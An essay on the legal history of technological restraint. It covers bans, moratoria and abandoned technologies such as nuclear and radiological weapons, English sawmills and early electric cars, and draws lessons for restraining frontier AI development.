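# Legal research on restraining technologies and its lessons for frontier AI

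## What technology restraint means and where the legal question came from

Technology restraint is a deliberate decision to delay, limit or forgo developing or deploying a technology that someone had reason to pursue. Governments, companies, laboratories and sometimes whole scientific fields make such decisions. In 1969, for example, the United States gave up biological weapons that it already knew how to build. Law can impose restraint through a ban or a licence requirement. It can also make a state's voluntary choice binding, as a treaty on biological weapons did three years later. Some legal scholars now study these cases together because proposals to slow or stop work on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made past restraint relevant again. These scholars ask which attempts at restraint have worked and whether the same means would work on AI.

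### Restraint, delay, regulation and failure

Scholars define technological restraint differently. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defines it as withholding a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment, and treats delay as a milder strategy. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI, is stricter about motive, requiring that an actor expected substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harms to others. A state that gave up a weapon purely out of fear for its own safety would not qualify, though it could under Maas's definition. The project is less strict about duration, and Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) also counts actors who went ahead with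 unusual hesitation or caution.

The wider definition, which includes deliberate delay, is more useful for legal purposes because so many legal measures are partial or temporary. For example, *Germline genome editing*, a paper on heritable changes to human DNA, points out that a moratorium is by definition a temporary suspension.

Delay in developing a technology counts as restraint only if somebody chose it. The flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years, probably because nobody had thought of it earlier. Failure doesn't count either, so an air force that cancels an aircraft because it cannot fly is not showing restraint. Failure and restraint look much alike afterwards because in both cases the machine does not exist, and Maas warns that observers tend to assume an abandoned technology could never have worked.

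Regulation is harder to separate from restraint. Ordinary regulation sets the terms on which an activity goes ahead. When the US Congress required safer brakes and couplers on trains in 1893, it wanted the trains to keep running. Much of what people call AI law is of this kind. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decision-making software. The aim of restraint is to have less of a technology, or to have it later. But a licence that takes ten years to obtain may stop a technology as surely as a ban, whatever the legislature intended, so the difference is partly one of degree.

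### The stages at which law can act

A legal rule can apply to research, development, deployment, use or trade. Biological weapons, which are germs or toxins prepared for hostile purposes, show how much it matters which of these a rule covers.

The first stage is research, when no one involved may be thinking about weapons. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that in altering the mousepox virus they had unintentionally enabled it to overcome vaccine immunity. Other people might try the same with a human disease. A government could forbid such experiments, or allow them but restrict what the scientists publish. Both options risk losing knowledge that would help make better vaccines.

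Development means turning knowledge into a working product, and deployment means putting the product into service, which for a weapon includes stockpiling it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers both stages. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that no peaceful purpose justifies. The core prohibition does not mention research. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers use. It forbade germ warfare but left states free to build and store the weapons. The Convention also prohibits members from transferring such weapons to anyone, and many governments require licenses to export equipment such as large fermenters. Because vaccine makers also use fermenters, lawyers call this kind of technology dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful, or civilian and military, applications.

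The advantage of acting early is that nobody has to police the battlefield use of a weapon that was never developed. But early restrictions are less precise. A ban on altering viruses, for example, would restrict a great deal of legitimate work, while a ban on germ warfare restricts almost none. Curl and Rozenshtein find the same trade-off in AI policy, where interventions further upstream are blunter. Ex ante regulation aims to prevent harm, whether the technology is long established or not yet built. Ex post law, such as a suit for damages, applies after the harm has occurred.

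### How states bind themselves

A treaty is a written agreement by which states take on obligations under international law. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, usually given after it has signed the text and obtained approval at home. A state can sign a treaty without ever ratifying it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and the country never became a party. Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow in the belief that the law requires it, and these rules can bind a state that has signed nothing. Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and commitments that guide conduct but have no legal force.

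There is no world legislature to impose these arrangements on states. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a state that wants to keep its weapons programme can usually stay out. States that do join will want verification, a way to check that the other parties are keeping the agreement.

### How developers make a frontier AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one requires chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A few companies design the best of these chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. Developers install tens of thousands or more of them in data centres, or rent time on them from cloud companies. Developers also need data, such as text, computer code and images, which they collect from the internet, license from its owners or generate with other models.

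A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. In a training run, software feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After weeks or months of this, over trillions of fragments, the model has absorbed a great deal about language and the world. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check, until it can work as an assistant or carry out long tasks. Training compute is the total number of computing operations used in all this training. A law can set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute that developers may not exceed or that triggers legal duties.

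Training produces a file of weights. The developer may keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish the file for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the copies. The developer may also use the model internally before any release, and a rule that applies only to release would not cover that use.

The law can intervene at each step. Curl and Rozenshtein list seven groups that a rule might target: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that build applications, supporting platforms, and end users. In the categories used for the biological example, an export control on chips acts on trade, a permit for a training run acts on development, a condition on release acts on deployment, and a penalty for making fraudulent videos acts on use. A regulator deals with buildings full of scarce hardware until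 training ends, and then with a file that a thief can copy.

### From relinquishment to a legal research question

Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, brought the idea of giving up whole lines of technology to a wide audience. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and was worried about genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules).

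Joy warned that the products of these fields might copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy thought no one could build a defence in the time available, and feared that defences would be at least as dangerous as the threat. An artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, for example, might turn on living things. Escape into space would abandon most of humanity, and the danger might follow. The only option Joy saw left was relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

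Joy cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Such weapons take great effort to invent but are easy for others to duplicate, so a country that invents them may arm its enemies. Joy admitted that verification would be harder in the new fields than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests release detectable radioactivity, and military nuclear work is reasonably separable from civilian work, whereas private companies would pursue genetics and robotics for profit. The essay therefore called for a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. This was a weak model because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system.

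Critics attacked the precedent. The reply *Wait a Nano-Second…* says that after the American renunciation, the Soviet Union created a research organisation called Biopreparat, enlarged its stocks of anthrax and turned smallpox into a weapon. The reply presents this expansion as a result of the American decision, which is difficult to show because Soviet work on germ weapons was already decades old. The objection is still serious, because the American restraint lasted while the Soviet Union joined the treaty and broke it. Anyone who calls the case a success has to say whose restraint they are counting. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, argued instead in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable, and proposed ethical guidelines and oversight.

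A fuller legal answer came from Glenn Harlan Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, compared a prohibition with two alternatives, confining the work to classified military programmes and allowing civilian research under modest regulation. Prohibition, on this account, faces four problems:

- **Definition.** A ban on "assemblers", the molecule-building devices that caused most of the alarm, would leave legal nearly all the research that leads to them. A broader ban would catch precision chipmaking and much of biotechnology.
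- **Concealment.** Researchers were already building the necessary microscopes themselves, and no enrichment plant or unusual chemical would give a secret laboratory away.
- **Bureaucracy.** Officials would have to approve any research near the forbidden area in advance, which would slow honest scientists and miss the hidden ones.
- **Perfection.** A ban that stopped 99.999 percent of the work could leave the remainder to rogue states, which would then hold a monopoly.

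These objections do not apply equally to every technology. How easily work can be hidden depends on physical facts about the technology, and a large AI training run is much harder to hide than a home-made microscope. The argument from perfection depends on a single violator being able to do about as much harm as many. If that is true, an incomplete ban may be worse than none. But an incomplete ban can still help if harm grows with the number of people doing the work, or if gaining time is valuable. Reynolds allowed that a moratorium on particular aspects of nanotechnology might one day be appropriate.

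Other legal scholars were meanwhile asking what different technologies have in common. Bennett Moses (2007) observed in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* that more than forty law journals claimed to cover law and technology, but interest in a general theory was recent. A companion article, *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), identified four kinds of legal problem that follow technological change. People may call for special laws to ban, restrict or encourage the new technology. Courts may be unsure how existing rules apply to it. Existing rules may cover too much or too little, and some may no longer be justified. Assisted reproduction raised all four problems. Legislators considered prohibiting in vitro fertilisation, and it was unclear whether an embryo in a laboratory was a person or property. Stealing an embryo carried no criminal penalty in most jurisdictions,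 and at least one court had held that a woman who used a donor's sperm had committed adultery.

Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, looked to earlier technologies for guidance on nanotechnology. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, named the field "techlaw" and, like Bennett Moses, took technology to mean the tools and techniques that extend human capability, excluding legal and social systems. Scholars in this field often write about the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules about it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, treat this problem as a central difficulty in regulating transformative AI.

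Most of this work considers a technology once it is emerging. Bennett Moses wrote that until something becomes possible, there is no need to decide whether the law should permit it. A proposal for restraint calls for that decision earlier, because waiting until the technology is possible may be too late.

Some lawyers think the whole enterprise is mistaken. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a recurring sequence in which a breakthrough provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established firms and suppresses experimentation. On this view, the common law, the general body of judge-made rules on matters such as negligence and contract, already supplies the most powerful tools. The disagreement with Joy is largely about what kind of harm to expect. A suit for damages works when somebody survives to sue and the defendant can pay. Joy's essay cites an argument that liability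 could never make a nanotechnology developer bear the cost of destroying the biosphere. If harms of that size are a real possibility, the common law offers little protection against them. The case against special legislation is much stronger for ordinary injuries.

Maas connected Joy's question to this legal scholarship in a 2022 essay. Maas asked lawyers to investigate when restraint might be necessary, where it is viable and how legal intervention could help achieve and maintain it, and listed many abandoned or postponed technologies as a reason for less pessimism. The inquiry was meant to go beyond treaties to how law influences policymakers' views of a technology, the behavior of rival institutions and where investment in hardware goes. Maas described restraint as a backup strategy and did not recommend it for AI, conceding that AI lacks several features that seem to have made restraint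 easier before, such as a single institution in charge of the work or a long development path with no profitable product along the way.

By 2026, the question also included how long governments would remain able to restrain advanced AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines which world events and changes in AI development would make later intervention harder, even for a government that had decided to intervene.

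## Which historical cases count as restraint

Kurzweil's reply to Joy, that the new technologies were coming anyway, is one version of the common claim that somebody will build any technology that is powerful and possible. Historical evidence cannot refute the broadest version, which has no time limit, because a defender can always say that the technology will be built later. A narrower version is that a state or company that holds back loses money or military strength, while a less scrupulous rival builds the technology anyway. Historical evidence can test this version, since it implies that people rarely give up technologies that promise them large rewards.

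People still make this claim. Rogers (2025), in *Emphasizing Deliberation and Critical Thinking in an AI Hype World*, writes that banning or abandoning technology is unlikely to work and would probably not be beneficial, and recommends using it more slowly and deliberately. The economist Matt Clancy gives arguments on both sides. There are a vast number of possible technologies, inventors explore them haphazardly, and a design that gets an early lead tends to keep it. But few designs may be useful, and inventors may discover the same regularities of nature by many routes.

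Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that belief in technological inevitability has real consequences when influential people hold it, even if technology does not drive history. For example, a government that expects a weapon to appear no matter what it does has little reason to negotiate about it.

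### Maas's survey

Maas answered the claim by collecting counterexamples. In online comments, Maas described a list of about 160 candidate cases, called it preliminary and said that many of them needed much more investigation. The list includes restraint that one actor chose alone, restraint that several coordinated, and restraint that outsiders imposed. Maas also gave each case a subjective rating for how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to advanced AI. The essay in Verfassungsblog sorts the delays by their apparent cause:

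| Apparent cause of delay | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle |
| Doubt about whether the law allowed it | Mechanised sawmills in England |
| Local culture | Electric cars in the United States |
| Government policy | A 250-year firearms ban under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns |
| Political or bureaucratic conflict | India's nuclear weapons programme and early Soviet long-range missiles |
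| Earlier investment choices | Neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, after money and hardware had gone to rule-based AI |

Maas separately lists the technologies that people planned and then dropped. They include a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and OGAS, an early Soviet version of the internet. The largest group is nuclear weapons programmes. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 that states considered or began, most of which they abandoned.

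One sound case is enough to refute the claim that tempting and dangerous technologies always get built. But even 160 sound cases would not show how often restraint happens, because there is no matching count of the technologies that were built. Each case also needs to be checked for whether the technology could have worked, whether anyone with the means wanted it, and whether law or a shared norm changed what they did.

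### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons clearly work, but counts of the states that pursued them vary. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. Another announcement of the paper by Bleek gives 16 launched programmes. In the codebook for their own data, the political scientists Jo and Gartzke record no programme for Australia, because its work was part of a British project, and none for Egypt, because its ambitions never became a programme.

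The conclusion depends on which countries are counted. Of the 31 that explored nuclear weapons, 21 never acquired one, which fits Maas's statement that most programmes ended in abandonment. But of the 17 that launched a programme, 10 succeeded, so most governments that committed to building the bomb got it. The high rate of abandonment comes largely from countries that explored the idea and went no further, and some of those may have stopped because it was too difficult or expensive.

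The stronger cases are countries that gave up more. South Africa built a small nuclear arsenal and dismantled it. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union, as the former American diplomat Adam Scheinman (2021) recounts, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Iraq does not count as restraint, because international inspectors dismantled its programme after it lost a war in 1991.

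The effect of law is harder to establish. Scheinman notes that Argentina and Brazil gave up their presumed programmes after civilians replaced military rulers. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists both among the states with active weapons programmes that had declined to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither had joined when its programme ended. Treaty membership therefore cannot explain why they stopped, and domestic politics is a better explanation. Maas accepts that legal tools cannot bring about changes of regime.

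A statistical study posted by the Rising Powers Initiative, a foreign-policy research programme, found that the non-proliferation regime discourages states without a nuclear programme from starting one, but makes states that already have one less likely to give it up. If that is right, the law mainly affects countries that never started a programme. Those countries do not appear in a list of abandoned programmes, so Maas's figure would leave out the cases of most interest to lawyers. The finding needs some caution because few states have ever built the bomb, a problem that Scheinman raises about all judgments of this kind.

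Some of these programmes count as restraint in the broad sense, because the government could probably have acquired nuclear weapons but decided not to. Fewer would meet AI Impacts' stricter test of motive.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. American officials were considering such weapons by May 1941, and some people at the time thought them horrific but inevitable. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, compares programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Iraq and, on thinner evidence, Egypt. Three of these countries tested devices, but none of the five is known to have deployed any.

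Engineers could build and test radiological weapons, but the weapons were hard to stockpile. Military planners needed material that gave off intense radiation and had a half-life (the time in which half of it decays) of between several weeks and about a year, so any suitable material would weaken in storage. The Americans chose tantalum-182, which has a half-life of under four months. They never had a dedicated plant to make it, because plutonium for nuclear bombs took priority.

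Demand for radiological weapons was real at first but then shrank. American scientists persuaded the military to run tests but could not win over the wider armed services, Congress or the White House. The Soviet programme ran for about a decade from 1947 and had more senior backers, but they had gone by 1958. *Death Dust*, Kaplan's interview with three of the book's authors, says that both countries came to see these weapons as less useful than chemical and nuclear ones. The Americans also felt less need to compete because they did not know how active the Soviet programme was. Britain lost interest after testing its first nuclear bomb in October 1952.

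Law cannot have caused the United States and the Soviet Union to abandon radiological weapons, because both had stopped work on them long before they proposed a treaty banning them. The proposal failed, partly because states could not agree on what counted as a radiological weapon. Norms mattered little. In their summary of the Soviet case, Potter and colleagues rank health and safety among the lesser reasons the programme ended.

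Governments that drop one weapon because they prefer a more destructive one are not showing restraint in any useful sense, so this case should be removed from the list. It is still some evidence against the inevitability claim, because people who thought the weapons were inevitable were wrong.

### English sawmills

Sawmills powered by wind and water were used in continental Europe for centuries before they became common in England. A Dutch mill could saw in four or five working days what took sixty days by hand. Maas attributes the English delay to a widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed sawmills. If this belief fully explains the delay, it kept a profitable machine out of common use for generations.

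A builders' dictionary of 1734 stated that Parliament had prohibited sawmills to protect the sawyers' trade, and later reference books repeated the claim. Cooney (1991), in *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills*, searched the surviving parliamentary records and found no such Act. The only official action Cooney found was Charles I forbidding the use of one wind-powered sawmill in 1635. Robert Dossie, who campaigned for sawmills, wrote in 1768 that the false belief in a ban was perhaps the main reason so few people had tried to build them.

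Later events offer a fair test of Dossie's view. Dossie's book publicly denied that any ban existed. In 1767 a timber merchant, Charles Dingley, opened a large sawmill at Limehouse in London, and in 1768 a crowd led by sawyers attacked it. Parliament paid Dingley £2,000 and made it a serious crime to damage such mills. Anyone who had stayed out of the business for fear of the law now had little reason to. Yet Cooney finds no substantial growth in sawmilling until the 1820s, when steam power and changes in the timber trade made sawmills profitable. Cooney's follow-up article, *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills* (1998), reports that by 1795 the Limehouse mill had stood unused for many years.

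Cooney's main explanation is that England was short of timber and could buy boards already sawn abroad, often by Dutch mills. In Scotland, where a company could float logs down the River Spey, there were at least twenty sawmills by 1735. *London's First Commercial Sawmill* (Bowett 2008) supports the economic explanation with prices. In the 1750s import duty favoured whole oak logs over oak boards, but the boards were still cheaper because hand sawyers charged at least 18 pence to cut a standard one. That charge explains why merchants did not import logs to be cut by hand, but it does not explain the lack of sawmills, since a mill would have reduced the cost of sawing. Neither historian has accounts showing what an English mill could have earned.

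Bowett is more optimistic than Cooney about the years after 1769 and thinks Parliament's support opened the way for other mill owners. On either account, money mattered more than the imaginary Act. Belief in the Act may have deterred some investors, and so may the sawyers' hostility, which Cooney thinks could have been enough where expected profits were modest. This is at most a weak case of restraint, and English builders used machine-sawn wood throughout.

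### Early electric cars

In 1900 petrol, electric and steam cars were equal contenders in the United States, but within about ten years petrol had won. Maas attributes this to culture, arguing that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a reader of Maas's essay, found this deeply implausible and suggested instead that batteries were too weak until recent decades.

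Later evidence counts against both explanations. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) examined why petrol won in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*. Their data covered more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942, according to their article for Scientific American. Electric cars cost more, but not relative to their performance, and in the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. Petrol cars also had serious faults. Until an electric starter arrived in 1912, drivers started them with a hand crank, which frequently broke bones, according to Griffith Review's *All my friends are getting EVs*.

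Electric cars lacked places to charge. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that if electricity grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, the market would have favoured electric cars, especially in large cities. Bakker's commentary on the study, *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (2021), puts their possible market share at 68 to 79 percent if the grid had spread 20 years earlier. These estimates are counterfactual, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the direction.

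Electric cars were feasible and people wanted them, but they lost to competing products because their supporting network came too late. Nobody decided to withhold them, and no law or norm against them caused their decline. The case has some legal interest because governments influence which networks get built, but it is not an example of anyone holding back a network to slow a technology.

### Cost, immaturity and missing records

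Beyond cars, Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether the technologies on Maas's list had really failed for historical and cultural reasons, or whether they had been too expensive, too immature or of too little military use. Maas had already conceded in the essay that, in some cases, the people in charge stopped because they thought a technology was unworkable, too costly or redundant. In others, the cause seems to have been political instability, institutional infighting or diplomatic haggling. Maas found genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases.

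The reply refutes the idea that people abandon only what does not work, but it also greatly reduces the number of cases that count as restraint. A programme that stalls because two ministries are fighting over it has been delayed by accident, since nobody decided to forgo it. Of the four cases examined here, only some of the nuclear programmes are still clear examples.

High cost can itself be a result of restraint. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued*, the present title of Korzekwa's 2023 article for AI Impacts, uses nuclear power as its example. Until around 1970, plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then raised construction costs, both directly and by reducing the number of plants built, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Someone looking only at today's prices might conclude that nuclear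 power lost out because it was expensive, and miss the political decisions that made it more expensive.

Poor records distort the count as well. A technology that nobody built leaves no product and often no public file. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, find the same problem in AI, where outsiders see little of the decisions companies make before releasing a system. The history of radiological weapons, for example, is hard to research. The British government closed its files on the subject in 2018 without explanation and reopened them two years later. Some of the inspectors who had investigated Iraq's weapons, including very senior ones, did not know or could not clearly remember the details of its radiological programme. For these reasons Maas thinks the survey probably undercounts restraint.

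A researcher who looks for abandoned technologies will find many that were never going to work, but whose planners had good reason to describe the cancellation as prudence. Counting these cases as restraint inflates the total. Nobody knows the size of this overcount or of the opposing undercount, so there is no good reason to assume that they cancel out.

Causes are even harder to identify when every case has the same outcome. All five radiological programmes stopped short of deployment, so researchers cannot tell which obstacle was decisive by comparing them only with one another. They would need to include a weapon that faced similar obstacles but was still deployed. Potter and colleagues partly do this by following the chemical and nuclear programmes that competed for the same money.

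### Cases chosen by a stricter test

AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. Its collection *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates technologies that people resisted because of harm to others from those that went undeveloped for other reasons. By late 2023 it listed three cases of resistance, all investigated by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger, and a longer set of plausible cases that nobody on the project had examined.

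The three cases are geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), nuclear power, and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in reduced warming and cost perhaps a thousandth of that. Infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. In all three cases the main obstacle was social disapproval, which was especially powerful when backed by enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have risked a fine and the loss of its standing in medicine.

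These cases answer the complaint about cost better than most of Maas's do, but AI Impacts has a serious doubt about them, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public. A vaccine maker could not have collected the value of all the lives saved by an earlier vaccine, and no country would receive the whole benefit of a cooler planet. The value that any single actor passed up may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

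This doubt applies less to nuclear power, because AI Impacts estimates that switching to it from coal could save tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States alone. Nuclear power also shows the effect of law most clearly. Italy banned it, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. France, with different rules and a more favourable public, came to get most of its electricity from reactors.

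## What a moratorium is and what it is for

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. It therefore includes a plan for reversing the decision, which governments usually don't make when they dismantle their bombs or ban nuclear power. The word comes from Roman law, under which an emperor could grant a debtor more time to pay. Lawyers later extended the term to the suspension of almost anything.

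Calls for moratoria are common, but scholars have written little about how moratoria work. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, found only three earlier works that tried to generalise, and thought all three had weak foundations. Robert Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission asked whether research moratoria work, and drew its conclusions from two cases. Lieberman, Gray and Groom (2012) also used two cases, whaling and genetically modified products. Yin (2012) made broader claims about moratoria in international law, but Herzog and Parson considered the evidence perfunctory.

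Herzog and Parson, both at the UCLA School of Law, examined twelve past moratoria to learn what a moratorium on climate engineering might achieve. They had found eighteen proposals for one, most of which never explained what good it would do. Seven of the past moratoria came from diplomacy and five from biology and biotechnology. The study included only moratoria that took effect, formally or in practice, and that at least some supporters had meant to be temporary or conditional. This selection is reasonable for studying how moratoria work, but it can't show how often a call for one succeeds.

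### Scope, actors and termination conditions

Anyone designing a moratorium has to specify which activities it suspends (its scope), who adopts it and whom it binds (its actors), and when it ends (its termination conditions). The people or states that adopt a moratorium may differ from those it binds. It might end after ten years, when some measurable event happens, or when a majority of the members vote to end it.

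How a moratorium can be enforced depends largely on who imposes it. A group that restrains itself can often do no more than try to persuade members who waver, whereas a government can withhold money or punish violators. The conditions for ending a voluntary moratorium may also be only a shared expectation.

A moratorium temporarily stops an activity, whereas ordinary regulation lets it continue under rules. A ban also stops the activity, but with no built-in expectation that it will resume. A moratorium can lead to a ban, to resumption, or to resumption under new rules.

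The line between a moratorium and a ban is not always clear. In 1991 the members of the Antarctic Treaty agreed to prohibit all mineral activity on the continent except scientific research. Herzog and Parson call this a fifty-year moratorium, because after fifty years the members may hold a conference at which a majority can adopt rules for mining. But the prohibition doesn't lapse after fifty years, so a lawyer could also call it a ban with unusually detailed exit terms. The United States insisted on a term under which any member may withdraw if a change permitting mining has not come into force within three years, and may start mining two years later. A country that wanted to mine would therefore have to wait about five years, which would give the others time to negotiate.

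### Suspending an activity to study its risks

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to assess a danger and find ways to control it. It suits activities whose possible harm is severe but poorly understood and whose existing controls are inadequate. These activities are usually growing fast enough that continuing them would make matters worse. The suspension has to be collective, because a laboratory or company that stops alone achieves little while the others continue.

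Some people who do the risky work may support such a moratorium because they share the public's concern. Others may doubt the danger but support it because they expect outsiders to impose clumsier rules otherwise. Herzog and Parson see both motives in the molecular biologists who paused certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974.

The scope of a moratorium must allow people to do the research, assess the risk and write the controls while it runs. This was easy for gene splicing because the main fear was that an altered organism would escape, and scientists could improve containment without running the dangerous experiments. It is harder for climate engineering, where a small outdoor trial differs from full deployment only in size. Parson and the physicist David Keith proposed two thresholds, with a moratorium above the higher one and permitted research below the lower one. They left the rules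 for work between the thresholds to be settled as knowledge grew. A risk-management moratorium succeeds if people inside and outside the field come to trust the decision that follows it, whether that is to resume, restrict or stop.

The study may also settle nothing, as happened with radioactive waste at sea. Countries routinely dumped it there from the 1940s. The London Convention of 1972 banned dumping the most dangerous waste but not low-level waste, which is bulky and expensive to treat on land. Greenpeace began a campaign against all radioactive dumping in 1978, and in 1983 the treaty's members adopted a voluntary moratorium until experts could report two years later. The experts reached no conclusion about the risks of low-level waste. The members then extended the moratorium indefinitely and appointed another panel to consider political, economic and social questions as well as science.

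Compliance was poor. Britain planned to keep dumping, but its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. A Russian report disclosed in 1993 that the Soviet Union had dumped routinely. In October of that year, Russia dumped hundreds of tons of waste in the Sea of Japan. When Greenpeace accused Russia of breaking international law, the Russian environment minister replied that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it.

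After six years of work, the second panel had found no evidence of significant harm. The members banned the practice anyway in 1993, with five abstentions and no votes against. Russia did not accept the ban until 2005, after Japan had promised to help pay for a treatment plant.

This moratorium failed as risk management because the assessment did not decide the outcome. Greenpeace had doubted from the start that science could settle the matter, and it got everything it wanted. The ten-year delay gave opponents time to make dumping politically damaging and governments time to find other ways to dispose of the waste.

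### Suspending an activity that some people think is wrong

Some opponents of an activity object to it on moral grounds, regardless of its risks. They would prefer a ban, but if they lack the votes they may settle for a moratorium and hope to make it permanent. Herzog and Parson call this a principled-conflict moratorium. An outside authority imposes it, and Herzog and Parson expect the people whose work it stops will never support it. The evidence for this is slim, since only one of the twelve cases, American research on fetal tissue, is purely this type.

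Such a moratorium is mainly a period of more politics. To win a vote, moral opponents usually need allies who worry about safety, so the moratorium often comes with an expert panel. The panel's findings may persuade those allies but seldom change the opponents' minds. Success is also hard to define, because a partial victory for one side sets the other back. Both sides may still gain if the delay calms a violent dispute, or if scientists find a way around the objection.

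Countries supported the moratorium on commercial whaling both on moral grounds and out of concern about risk. By the mid-twentieth century, hunters had ruined most commercial whale stocks, and many people later came to think killing whales was wrong in itself. Whaling nations had founded the International Whaling Commission to manage their industry, but countries opposed to whaling joined until they held the three-quarters majority needed to change catch limits. In 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7 to set every commercial limit at zero from 1986. It was to reassess the decision after its scientists reported on sustainable catches in 1990.

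The scientists reported that hunters could safely take limited numbers from some stocks. The members still declined to lift the moratorium until the Commission had new procedures for enforcing quotas, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. Talks on those procedures then stalled.

The voting rule largely explains why the whaling moratorium has lasted. Catch limits stay at zero until three-quarters of the voting members agree to raise them, so opponents of whaling need only slightly more than a quarter of the votes to keep the moratorium. Promising a review is a weak way to ensure a moratorium ends if nothing follows when the review favours resumption.

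States determined to keep whaling found ways to avoid the moratorium. Norway's formal objection exempted it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan killed thousands of whales under an exception for research, then left the Commission in 2019 and openly resumed commercial hunting. Herzog and Parson still found that catches were much lower than before the moratorium, although demand for whale products had been falling for decades.

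### Suspending provocative acts during a negotiation

In a bargaining moratorium, the parties know roughly what they want and expect some deal to benefit them all. The danger is that one of them will give in to temptation before they reach a deal, for example by seizing part of what they are negotiating over, so they agree to suspend such acts. They adopt the moratorium themselves, and it has to be even-handed enough for all of them to comply. It succeeds if it lasts until they reach agreement or the dispute stops mattering.

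The freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica is the most durable example. By the 1940s seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised nobody else's. A country could strengthen its position by building another base, which gave its rivals a reason to build one too. Chile suggested freezing all claims for five to ten years. Governments tried a similar arrangement informally during a joint scientific programme in 1957–58, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 made the freeze law.

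The treaty leaves existing claims as they were, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can create or enlarge a claim. A new base therefore no longer brings any legal advantage. The parties never resolved who owns what, and they have not needed to in more than sixty years.

A moratorium on drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had a clearer end. Mexico feared that American companies would drain shared oil reservoirs from the American side of the border. In 2000 the two countries agreed not to drill within 1.4 nautical miles of a new boundary for ten years, and they later extended the moratorium. They signed an agreement on shared reservoirs in 2012, and the moratorium ended when that agreement took effect. The United States only had to delay drilling in a narrow strip.

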